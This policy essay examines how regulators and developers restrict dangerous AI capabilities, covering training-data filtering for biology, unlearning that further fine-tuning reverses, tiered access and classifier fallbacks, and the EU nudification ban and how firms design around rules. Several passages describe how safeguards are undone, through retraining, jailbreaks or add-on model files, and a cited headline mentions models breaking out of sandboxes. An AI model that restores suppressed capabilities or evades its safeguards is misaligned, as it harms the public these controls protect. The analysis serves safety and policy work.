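A rule that targets one dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a virus, usually assumes that developers can remove or restrict it without harming the rest of the model. Developers can keep the relevant material out of the training data, remove the knowledge from a finished model, or leave the capability in place and limit who can use it. These methods have so far worked well for some kinds of factual knowledge but poorly for skills such as hacking, which overlap heavily with useful skills.

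### Keeping biology out of the training data

A developer can try to keep a language model from learning about a subject by removing text on that subject before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with "dual-use" biology, which has both harmless and harmful applications. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text and others on the same amount of filtered text.

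The filter used a list of technical terms found in about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. It flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, just over 8 per cent of the total. The strictest version dropped all the flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to let back in those that looked harmless. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training.

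The researchers then tested the models on a public benchmark of biology questions that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous knowledge. The benchmark was seriously flawed because always picking the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46 per cent. The researchers removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The researchers observed no loss on tests of other subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

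The filtered models' lack of dangerous knowledge also persisted when O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this further training as models whose safeguards were added after the original training.

Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.06 per cent of the text in the original training run, and the researchers say it is not a very large amount. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good text than paying for computation. The benchmark and its documents, which cover only a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

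A regulator could turn this kind of experiment into a performance standard. The regulator would require that restoring a capability take at least a stated share of the original training computation, instead of asking whether the developer had removed it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) applies a similar measure to models trained on protein sequences, comparing several model sizes and amounts of filtering.

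Developers of biology models already filter their training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 on the missing genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. Nobody knows how much the filter achieved, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with. A rule that relies on filtering would therefore have to require developers to train at least a small unfiltered version for comparison.

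### Where filtering falls short

The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small. The largest Llama 3.1 model has almost 60 times as many parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues didn't train theirs to act as chatbots or agents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used even smaller models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They found that filtering hurt performance on the unwanted subject more as models got larger. That trend is encouraging, but they measured it only in models far smaller than the ones that worry governments.

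Filtering a model's training data also helps only until somebody supplies the missing information. The filtered models did well on biology questions when testers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, so an AI system with a search tool could make up for much of what its model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same search tool could look up the answer without the model. This is a fair point about a single fact, but it is less convincing for a project that requires combining hundreds of papers, which is the sort of work people give to models. The researchers also see an advantage, because a developer could offer everyone the filtered model and connect only trusted users to a database of the sensitive material.

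Filtering training data has worked less well for behaviour than for knowledge. Two other research groups filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model can be abusive without precise knowledge, whereas technical facts about a virus come from a small number of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

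Filtering dangerous text out of training data also removes useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment on a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter removed only the articles classed as biology. A strict one also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, because those articles also contain biology. The developer therefore has to choose between leaving in some of the unwanted knowledge and losing knowledge of other subjects, such as chemistry. Rathi and Radford try to reduce this loss by filtering individual tokens, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents.

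In the Wikipedia experiment, the researchers also tried reserving part of the network for biology during training and erasing that part afterwards. For the same loss of other knowledge, this method removed more biology than either filter did. The experiment is a long way from showing that the method works in large models. If it does, a developer could keep one copy with the reserved part for approved laboratories and release another without it.

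### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering the training data of an existing model only helps if the developer can afford to retrain the model. A law that bans a capability after a model has gone on sale would therefore create demand for "unlearning", the removal of knowledge from a trained model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with circuit breaking, one of the best methods, on the same 6.9-billion-parameter design. Circuit breaking is a short round of extra training that aims to leave the network's internal activity unchanged on harmless text. On unwanted text, the training pushes that activity in an unrelated direction so that the network can't use what it has read.

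At first this method worked about as well as filtering, with similarly small effects on general ability. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using an answer given in the prompt. But further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, unrelated to dangerous biology, quickly brought the knowledge back. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents could restore the capability by accident.

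Training of this kind probably suppresses knowledge without deleting it. Other methods of this type have failed within a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than keep their models ignorant by teaching them false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess the right answers. Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

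For a model that stays on its developer's servers, suppressing a dangerous capability may be enough, because customers can't freely retrain the model. For an open-weight model, a regulator should count a capability as removed only if it does not return after further training, including training not meant to restore it.

### Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

The leading companies mostly leave a dangerous capability in the model and control access to it. On 9 November 2026, for example, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, as it had done in June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. Organisations with beneficial projects in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme for their field.

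When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5.2, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* names Opus 4.8 as the substitute for hacking and Opus 5 for biology. Customers who use the model through their own software have to set up this fallback themselves. Many Fable users also have less privacy because Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, although eligible customers can use the model without this retention. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit the most powerful hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first.

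This approach seems to leave most of the model's other abilities intact. On one set of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards on and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2. A single test chosen by the seller is weak evidence, but the safeguards clearly didn't severely weaken the model at that kind of work.

Biologists have faced tighter restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the earlier Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because building a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. The new classifier allowed most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable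 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The filters have continued to improve. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests in early tests, with safeguards that Anthropic considers as strong as before. A developer can adjust filters in this way without changing the model's weights, whereas reversing a decision to remove virology from the training data would require training the model again.

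### What a filter costs

Most requests to a popular model are harmless, so even an accurate filter mostly blocks harmless ones. Take an invented service that receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest. It therefore stops

100 × 0.95 = 95 harmful requests

and

999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 legitimate ones,

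or about 53 legitimate requests for each harmful one. The errors also fall on a small group of people. If 10,000 of the requests come from lawful security work and all the errors land there, security workers lose half their requests, although the service can truthfully report an error rate of 0.5 per cent. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) put the share of sessions that triggered safeguards at under 5 per cent on average. That figure says little about a virologist's experience.

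Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, because nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses also hinders good ones. They measure it by multiplying two ratios:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught) × (effect on a caught misuse ÷ effect on a caught use)

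If the product is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the value it destroys. In the invented service there is about one misuse for every 10,000 uses. The targetedness ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.005 = 190, provided that a block stops a request completely. The product is then

0.019 × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use),

which is above 1 only if the average harmful request does at least 53 times as much harm as the average legitimate request does good. Serious help with a biological weapon would easily meet that condition, while help with a rude poem would not.

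Sending blocked requests to a weaker model improves the result. If legitimate users still get 80 per cent of the value and attackers get nothing useful, the break-even figure falls from 53 to about 11. The second assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the weaker models improve.

A filter's average results can hide how many more legitimate requests it blocks when it is made stricter. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's hacking classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. In the invented service, a wider margin might raise the share of harmful requests caught from 95 to 99 per cent and the share of legitimate ones blocked from 0.5 to 5 per cent. The stricter filter would stop four more harmful requests but block about 45,000 more legitimate ones, or more than 11,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. A regulator that demands a higher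 catch rate should compare these additional effects, because making a worthwhile filter stricter can do more harm than good.

### When to restrict a capability

Because of these drawbacks, Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer later measures that limit the damage from a misuse or punish the person responsible. A platform that removes a fake picture, or a prosecutor who investigates it, knows more about what the person did than the model's developer could have known. Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability is warranted when those measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and a narrowly targeted restriction is available.

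An app built to undress people in photographs is an easy case because it has little legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell call it "a blessing, not a curse" that a restriction may make such a product worthless. Targeted phishing emails are a hard case because they look like ordinary business correspondence. For these, Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating customers who keep making them, which interferes less with everyone else.

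Dangerous biology meets the conditions about later measures and scale, as nobody can recall a virus after its release. But Fable 5's original biology filter was barely targeted. Anderljung and Hazell don't say how to weigh the conditions against each other, so we can't use their framework to decide whether Anthropic was right to launch with that filter. They argue that very large harms justify spending more to make a restriction precise, and Anthropic did so over the summer.

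### Restricting cryptography findings

A company can also restrict access to discoveries its models have already made, but in July 2026 Anthropic's practice was to publish them. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital-signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attacks did not affect any system in use.

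In December two companies withheld more serious findings. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) says that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods or the exact timing. They say the public faces no immediate threat. Both companies are adding safeguards so that their commercial and internal models don't help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

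A day earlier, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had defended caution about disclosure but objected to slowing discovery. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT and co-founder of a company that sells encryption products, argues that people can trust a cipher only if it has survived serious attempts to break it, and that no one can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. The companies cite her with approval and announce no pause in research in their statement.

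Her argument is strong against stopping the research, because defenders can't replace a cipher they don't know is weak. It is weaker against a limit of a year or so on what anonymous customers can do with a model. A delay is useful even if rivals eventually make the same discovery, as long as defenders spend the time replacing the vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, and the value of the delay depends on whether everyone else moves as quickly.

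Making the new safeguards work is harder than keeping existing findings secret, because a researcher testing a proposed cipher needs the same mathematics as a spy who wants to read other people's messages. The company therefore has to check who the customer is.

### Which capabilities come apart

Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens is among the easier capabilities to separate from the rest of a model. It comes from a small part of the training data, and most users never need it. The ability to make sexual images of real people is another good candidate for removal. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data for its DALL-E 2 image model, and Stability AI did much the same for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which should make a model worse at such pictures without affecting its landscapes. For capabilities like these, a law could reasonably require removal and tests of how well it survives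 further training.

Dangerous and useful capabilities are harder to separate in practical biology. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Drug-discovery software has to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them. In 2021 two researchers set such a program to favor toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had generated more than 40,000 candidate toxins. Removing its ability to predict toxicity would have made it worse at designing safe drugs. Controlled access suits these capabilities better than removal, although researchers outside the approved institutions will be unable to use them.

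A model's coding skill can hardly be separated from its skill at attacking software. As with the hospital company's defensive tool, repairing a flaw means finding it first and often exploiting it. Text that teaches a model about flaws, such as bug reports, security patches and manuals, also teaches it to write sound software. Anthropic's June filter was aimed at one technique, but it also interrupted harmless coding more often.

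Coding and hacking scores also rose together in Anthropic's benchmark results. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, its model's score on a demanding coding test rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent, and its score on a test of hacking scenarios rose from 61.7 to 76.3. This doesn't prove that one skill produced the other, since the company may have trained for both. But the results offer no evidence that a developer can greatly improve a model's coding without also improving its hacking.

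A law that required developers to remove hacking ability would therefore probably force them to sell worse programming tools. A law could instead require them to check who gets the full capability, but that works only while the model stays on servers they control.

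## What happened when the EU banned one capability?

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Sexual images of real people are a favourable case for a feature-specific ban, because developers can separate the ability to make them from the rest of a model more easily than they can separate the ability to hack. There are only a few days of evidence on the ban's effects, but legislators had to settle many of the problems of such a ban when they wrote the law.

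### How the ban entered a simplification law

Before the ban, no single EU law specifically prohibited "nudification". Regulators relied instead on rules about data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability (Euronews, 2026). Those rules came under strain in late December 2025, when Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, gained a picture-editing feature. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, describe an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls that users made and shared directly on X. According to European Newsroom, Grok's developer, xAI, restricted such images in mid-January, after critics pointed out that users could swap women's clothes for bikinis and sometimes produce sexualised pictures of minors.

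The EU was already negotiating the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the AI Act. Reopening the Act gave campaigners a chance to add to Article 5, its list of prohibited practices. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes how child-protection groups used this chance. Some governments worried about the timetable. One member state wanted action on the images but did not want it to delay the package, according to comments the Council of the EU (2026) gathered in February and March. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reports that the Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and the Parliament on 26 March. The two institutions reached a deal on 7 May.

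### Two ways for a product to break the ban

The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two points to Article 5(1). Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activities. The system is lawful if the person has explicitly consented to that particular use. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, for which consent is no defence.

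A new paragraph, 1a, narrows both points. A provider breaks the ban only if it places a system on the market or puts it into service, and the system meets one of two tests.

The first test is whether the system is intended to produce such material. Like Germany's law on hacking tools, this test identifies blameworthy sellers, and it works for a website that advertises undressing strangers in photos. On its own, it would not cover a general retouching app that undresses people whenever a customer asks.

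The second test covers that app. A regulator must show that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions, and that users can get it without significant technical modification. The regulator must also show that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse.

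"Reproducible" presumably excludes a single lucky result, but the law sets no success rate or number of attempts. Suppose a trick gets past the app's filter once in 50 tries. Someone who tries 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one picture, so a patient user might consider the result reproducible even though the company considers it rare.

Recital 12, part of the explanatory preamble, lists safeguards a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. No provider has to use all of them, so the second test works more like a performance standard than a design standard. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. The standard will therefore rise as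 filters improve, without a new law.

The recital is less strict than the article, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome. A company whose filter stops 98 per cent of attempts would cite the recital, and a strict regulator would cite the article. EU courts use recitals to interpret articles but not to override them, so the company can't be sure of winning.

In the same recital, the legislators state that the ban should not prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate or manipulate images. A company may therefore train a model that can undress people in images, and may sell a product built on it if the safeguards are good enough. The ban regulates supply and use, although people call it a ban on a capability. Sadia Berdaï, who heads the AI unit at Luxembourg's data protection authority, told Soares (2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers,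 but Enforcement Remains Unclear*) that the ban "is not a strict prohibition" and concerns a system's purpose and use, "not the technology itself". She is right about what the law permits, but the technology still matters under the second test, because a provider needs safeguards only if its system can produce the material.

### Which images count

The legislators defined intimate parts as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. They also explained the terms "realistic" and "manipulate". In the table, point (ba) applies to pictures of adults made without consent.

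| Picture | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelike nude of a real woman standing on the moon | Yes | Her body has to look credible, but the setting doesn't |
| Nude cartoon of a politician | No | The body is not realistic |
| Lifelike nude of an invented adult | No | It shows no identifiable person |
| Real woman's dress replaced by a bikini | Usually no | The listed parts stay covered |
| Existing nude photograph with a new background | No | It exposes nothing more than before |
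| Existing nude photograph altered to show a sex act | Yes | It changes the nature of the depicted activity |

Virtual fitting rooms and medical simulations remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or if the person explicitly consents. Doctors may also use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

The list leaves out a lot. Grok's bikini pictures helped start the campaign for a ban, yet most such pictures of adults would fall outside it. So would the fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie that were circulating shortly before the Parliament's June vote. Soares also reports that Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence, objects that a fake picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab can seriously violate her privacy without being sexually explicit. A list of body parts can't cover that case,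 and although a broader definition could, it would also cover many ordinary edits and make it harder for companies to know what to filter.

A provider may lawfully sell an app for making nude pictures of consenting adults, but recital 12 calls for means of reliably collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A nudification site could claim to be such an app while only asking the person who uploads a photograph to tick a box. That should not count as an adequate safeguard, because it records the uploader's claim without any evidence from the person in the picture.

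### The test for users

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to generate or manipulate the prohibited material, which includes bypassing a lawful product's filters to do so. Producing the material by accident does not break the ban. Nor does a photographer break it by using a badly protected app only to retouch wedding pictures, even though the app's provider may be breaking the law.

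In the Swedish commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) reads the ban as also applying to private individuals. This reading is doubtful because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager at home who uses a website to turn a classmate's photograph into a nude image is therefore probably outside the ban, although the website is covered. Whether he has committed an offence depends mainly on criminal law, under which Recital 15 leaves room for prosecution.

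### Open-weight models

The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from its rules on prohibited practices. Recital 12 contains a smaller allowance. When people get round a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy". The developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded, so it might only have to correct the next version and publish a warning.

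The words "significant technical modification" matter even more, because the original developer probably passes the second test if people have to retrain the model before it will undress anyone. Whoever retrains it for that purpose and offers the result as a finished system becomes a provider and fails the first test. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had asked for this division of responsibility in April, in *Addition to the AI Act*, written on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a German human rights organisation. They argued that nobody can guarantee that a safeguard will never fail, and that whoever removes one should be liable.

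This leaves two gaps. First, the ban covers AI systems, and Alexandersson notes that distributing only a model's weights may not count as supplying one. Second, many users no longer need to modify a model themselves. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind these images, cites a count of almost 35,000 "deepfake" variants of open image models. Most were sexual and showed signs of being intended for making non-consensual images. Retraining a model is plainly a technical modification, but downloading a small add-on file and selecting it from a menu may not be a significant one. If it isn't, the developer of the original model might have to guard against add-ons made by other people.

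### The first morning

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were still accessible from both Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz checked the sites for Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide, according to the traffic-measurement company Similarweb.

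The two investigators then uploaded a photorealistic picture of a person who does not exist, to avoid violating anyone's privacy. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content. Eight started generating a nude version without payment, and six displayed the result for free. The sites' main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings about consent. At least two sites sent photographs to a model that they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

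These results are strong evidence that the largest sites did not shut down or leave the EU market when the ban began. They don't establish that any site broke the law with the test picture, because a nude of an invented adult is lawful. A site could reject real people's photographs and accept synthetic ones, although a site with such a filter would seem to have little reason to rely on checkboxes.

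The audit also can't measure the ban's effect, because the traffic figures are from October, before the ban applied, and nobody ran the same test a month earlier for comparison. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading sites in October 2025. The 38 million visits a year later suggest rapid growth, but the two lists may contain different sites. Visits also don't show how many pictures were made, since some visitors leave without making any.

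Checking ten dedicated sites also doesn't show whether mainstream companies strengthened their filters before December, and the second test might have had its earliest effect on those filters. Authorities need time to investigate, so a site that was online on the first morning might be gone by spring. Italy's result is a little more worrying than Germany's, because Berdaï had named Italy in June as one of the few countries whose national law already allowed enforcement.

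Mantzarlis concludes that regulators need either to see how the sites process uploaded pictures or to have a legally protected way of testing them with donated photographs of real people. Donated photographs would be a better test than synthetic ones. If the subject has agreed to the test, making the picture harms nobody, and the tester can check whether the site asks for any proof of that agreement. If a site undresses a real stranger after one click, its consent check does not work. The legislators dealt with testing explicitly for child abuse material, in Recital 13, which permits safety testing where national law provides a defence.

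### Who can act against a site

National authorities and the European Commission's AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms or search engines. It would therefore normally supervise Grok, while a national authority would supervise a small site that runs Qwen. According to Soares, only eight member states had designated a national authority as of June, and Berdaï said her agency could not enforce the AI Act until Luxembourg passed a law. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

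A violation can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million, so it matters for companies like Google or xAI. For small and medium-sized firms, Article 99 of the AI Act sets the limit at the lower of the two amounts. A nudification business with a turnover of €5 million would face a fine of at most €350,000, and a regulator would first have to find its owners. Taking the site off the market would probably hurt the business more than the fine.

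### App stores, search engines and hosts

The Commission began with the companies through which people find nudification apps. On the first day of the ban, it requested information from Meta, Apple's App Store, Google Play and Google Search, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. The Commission made these requests under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, because an app store or search engine does not itself supply the banned AI system. The requests do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, but any company that answers must go on record about what it does.

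In *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies online harms, counted more than 600 identical advertisements for nudification tools that Meta had shown to British users between April and July 2025, despite the company's commitment not to promote them. In March 2026, the group also found such apps still on Google Play and Apple's store, after other researchers had flagged them.

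The sites also depend on companies that most visitors never notice. *The Backbone of Abuse*, a peer-reviewed study by Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale published on 30 September 2026, mapped some of these companies. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), the researchers examined 400 web addresses between February and March and identified 88 sites that hosted AI-generated intimate images made without consent, including 38 dedicated to such images. They used web-analysis tools to trace the companies the sites relied on.

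Cloudflare, an American internet infrastructure company, accounted for 33 of the 43 times the researchers identified a hosting provider for the 38 dedicated sites. It also accounted for 34 of the 39 times they identified a domain-name service, which directs a typed address to a site. Google issued the security certificates for 31 of the sites. The researchers found 34 of the sites within the first two pages of Google results, but they searched for the sites by name or address, so this does not measure what a person looking up a victim would see.

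These 38 sites display finished pictures, but the EU ban covers the AI systems that make the pictures, so a regulator could enforce it perfectly and leave all 38 sites online. The tools do seem to depend on some of the same companies as these sites. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, an earlier review of 85 nudification websites, found that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them and that 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

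This concentration means that a few large companies could disrupt many sites at once, and a regulator can reach most of these companies more easily than an anonymous operator abroad. It is less certain that they would act without a legal duty. Cloudflare reported no voluntary domain terminations in the first half of 2025, but it listed 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material. Google said in response to the study that it could not investigate without the names of the sites. A site that loses one supplier may also find another. ISD found that linked groups of operators often run the sites and share hosting and legal arrangements that help them evade enforcement. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph* describes the services as adapting despite regulation and moderation.

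In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU should put duties on the whole supply chain. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them to sexual deepfakes, including about one in six of the women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages that combined a biography or portrait with a link to a nudification tool. The ban probably doesn't cover these pages, because a page that only links to a tool doesn't supply an AI system. They recommend covering gateway pages and the misuse of open-weight models. They also recommend imposing duties of care on app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars, and requiring search engines to remove every result for a domain that the authorities have seized.

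### Vagueness and free speech

Other critics think the ban already goes too far. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations, including Amnesty International, accepts that the harms are severe but calls the law's concepts of intimacy and sexual content potentially overbroad. The groups fear that companies will block too much, harming sex workers and restricting consensual adult expression, sexual health information and security research. They also argue that a provider should not be liable simply because somebody can "jailbreak" a general-purpose system (trick it past its safeguards).

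The legislators respond to the free-speech objection in recital 14. They accept that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, but consider the interference justified and "closely tailored". Point (ba) covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without their consent, and applies only when the system increases nudity or explicitness. Providers of systems with other purposes need only reasonable and adequate safeguards.

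That is a good answer on the definition, since a list of body parts is fairly precise. It is also a reasonable answer on jailbreaks, because a provider can comply with the law by having adequate safeguards and fixing them when people report a bypass. But it doesn't address excessive filtering. A filter can detect a naked body but not whether the person pictured consented, so a company that wants to avoid a fine will be tempted to block all realistic nudity. A sex worker would then be unable to use the tool to edit her own photographs, even though the law protects her right to make them.

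How much the ban adds to that problem depends on what companies were doing before. Markéta Gregorová, who worked on the law in the European Parliament, told Soares that most providers already had measures against such images and that their extra costs would be minimal. If so, the ban causes little extra filtering at those companies and prevents few extra images there. Most of its benefit would have to come from the dedicated sites and the few mainstream providers with weak safeguards.

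EDRi also objects to the procedure. Article 112 of the AI Act already provides for a yearly review of the prohibited practices, and the groups argue that using it would have allowed proper consultation, particularly with the people affected. They add that EU companies can still develop prohibited systems and export them. Legislators justified acting quickly by pointing to the spread of nudification apps, and Grok was certainly causing harm at the time. But the speed meant that companies had to comply before the Commission had settled its interpretation of the law.

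The Commission published draft guidelines on the new bans on 2 December, the day they began to apply, and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Companies most need to know how often a result must recur to be "reproducible", whether a downloaded add-on is a "significant technical modification", and what proof of consent is enough. The final guidelines will not settle these questions definitively. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* explains that the earlier guidelines, which the new ones will complement, are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

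## How do people get round a rule aimed at one capability?

Nine of the ten largest nudification websites stayed online when the EU's ban began, which may simply be disobedience. People who want to stay within the law, or at least avoid being taken to court, have other ways to keep a forbidden capability. A company can redesign its product so that it no longer fits the definition. A user can get the same result from a supplier the rule doesn't apply to, or by combining permitted tools. Lawmakers often respond by banning an effect instead of a list of products, and British drug law provides evidence of how well that works.

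### Redesigning the product

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips used to train AI. The rule covered chips that exceeded both of two limits, one on calculating speed and one on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, kept the calculating speed and cut the bandwidth. Its A100 exchanges data at 600 gigabytes a second. The A800, which it made for China, ran at 400 and was legal to sell there.

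CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that Nvidia redesigned its chips lawfully, but that US officials believed the new versions could offer "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The officials were proved right when DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which nearly matched the leading American models, on the H800, another of the redesigned chips.

The Commerce Department changed the rule in October 2023. It dropped the bandwidth test and restricted any chip that exceeded either the old performance limit or a new limit on "performance density", which is performance divided by the chip's area. Officials said the density limit would cover both the A800 and the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. The department also began requiring companies to give notice before exporting certain chips just below the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits.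 In April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too, but it relented in the summer. Each correction took a year or more, and Nvidia could sell the existing design in the meantime.

Veritone, an American video-analysis company, achieves much of what face recognition does by a different method. Its program Track searches video for a person by body size, gender, hair, clothing and accessories, then builds a timeline of where that person appears on different cameras. Because Track ignores faces, it falls outside most laws on face recognition. MIT Technology Review's *How a new type of AI is helping police skirt facial recognition* (2025) reported that Track had 400 customers, including police departments and universities. Veritone's chief executive said the "whole vision" behind Track was to help where the law forbids tracking faces. Biometric Update's *Veritone Track updated to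 include AI assisted vehicle tracking at scale* reports that Veritone has since extended Track to vehicles, which it follows by make and model without reading licence plates.

Whether Track defeats the purpose of a face-recognition ban depends on what that purpose was. Some cities acted because bad matches had led to wrongful arrests. Track may be less dangerous on that count because it doesn't put a name to a stranger, as a search of a photograph database can, though it could still confuse two people wearing the same coat. Other cities worried that police could follow people around, and Track lets them do much of that. Nathan Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave the example of someone who wears the same boots, coat and backpack all winter. The case is good evidence that a company will design around a definition, but much weaker evidence that any particular ban failed,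 partly because it was unclear in 2025 whether any police force used Track where face recognition was banned.

### Going to another supplier

Some police officers have got round a local ban on face recognition by having police in a nearby town run the searches. Austin, Texas, banned its police from using the technology in 2020. MacMillan (2024) reported in the Washington Post that Austin officers later received the results of at least 13 face searches from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. The officers had asked for the search by email in at least six of those cases.

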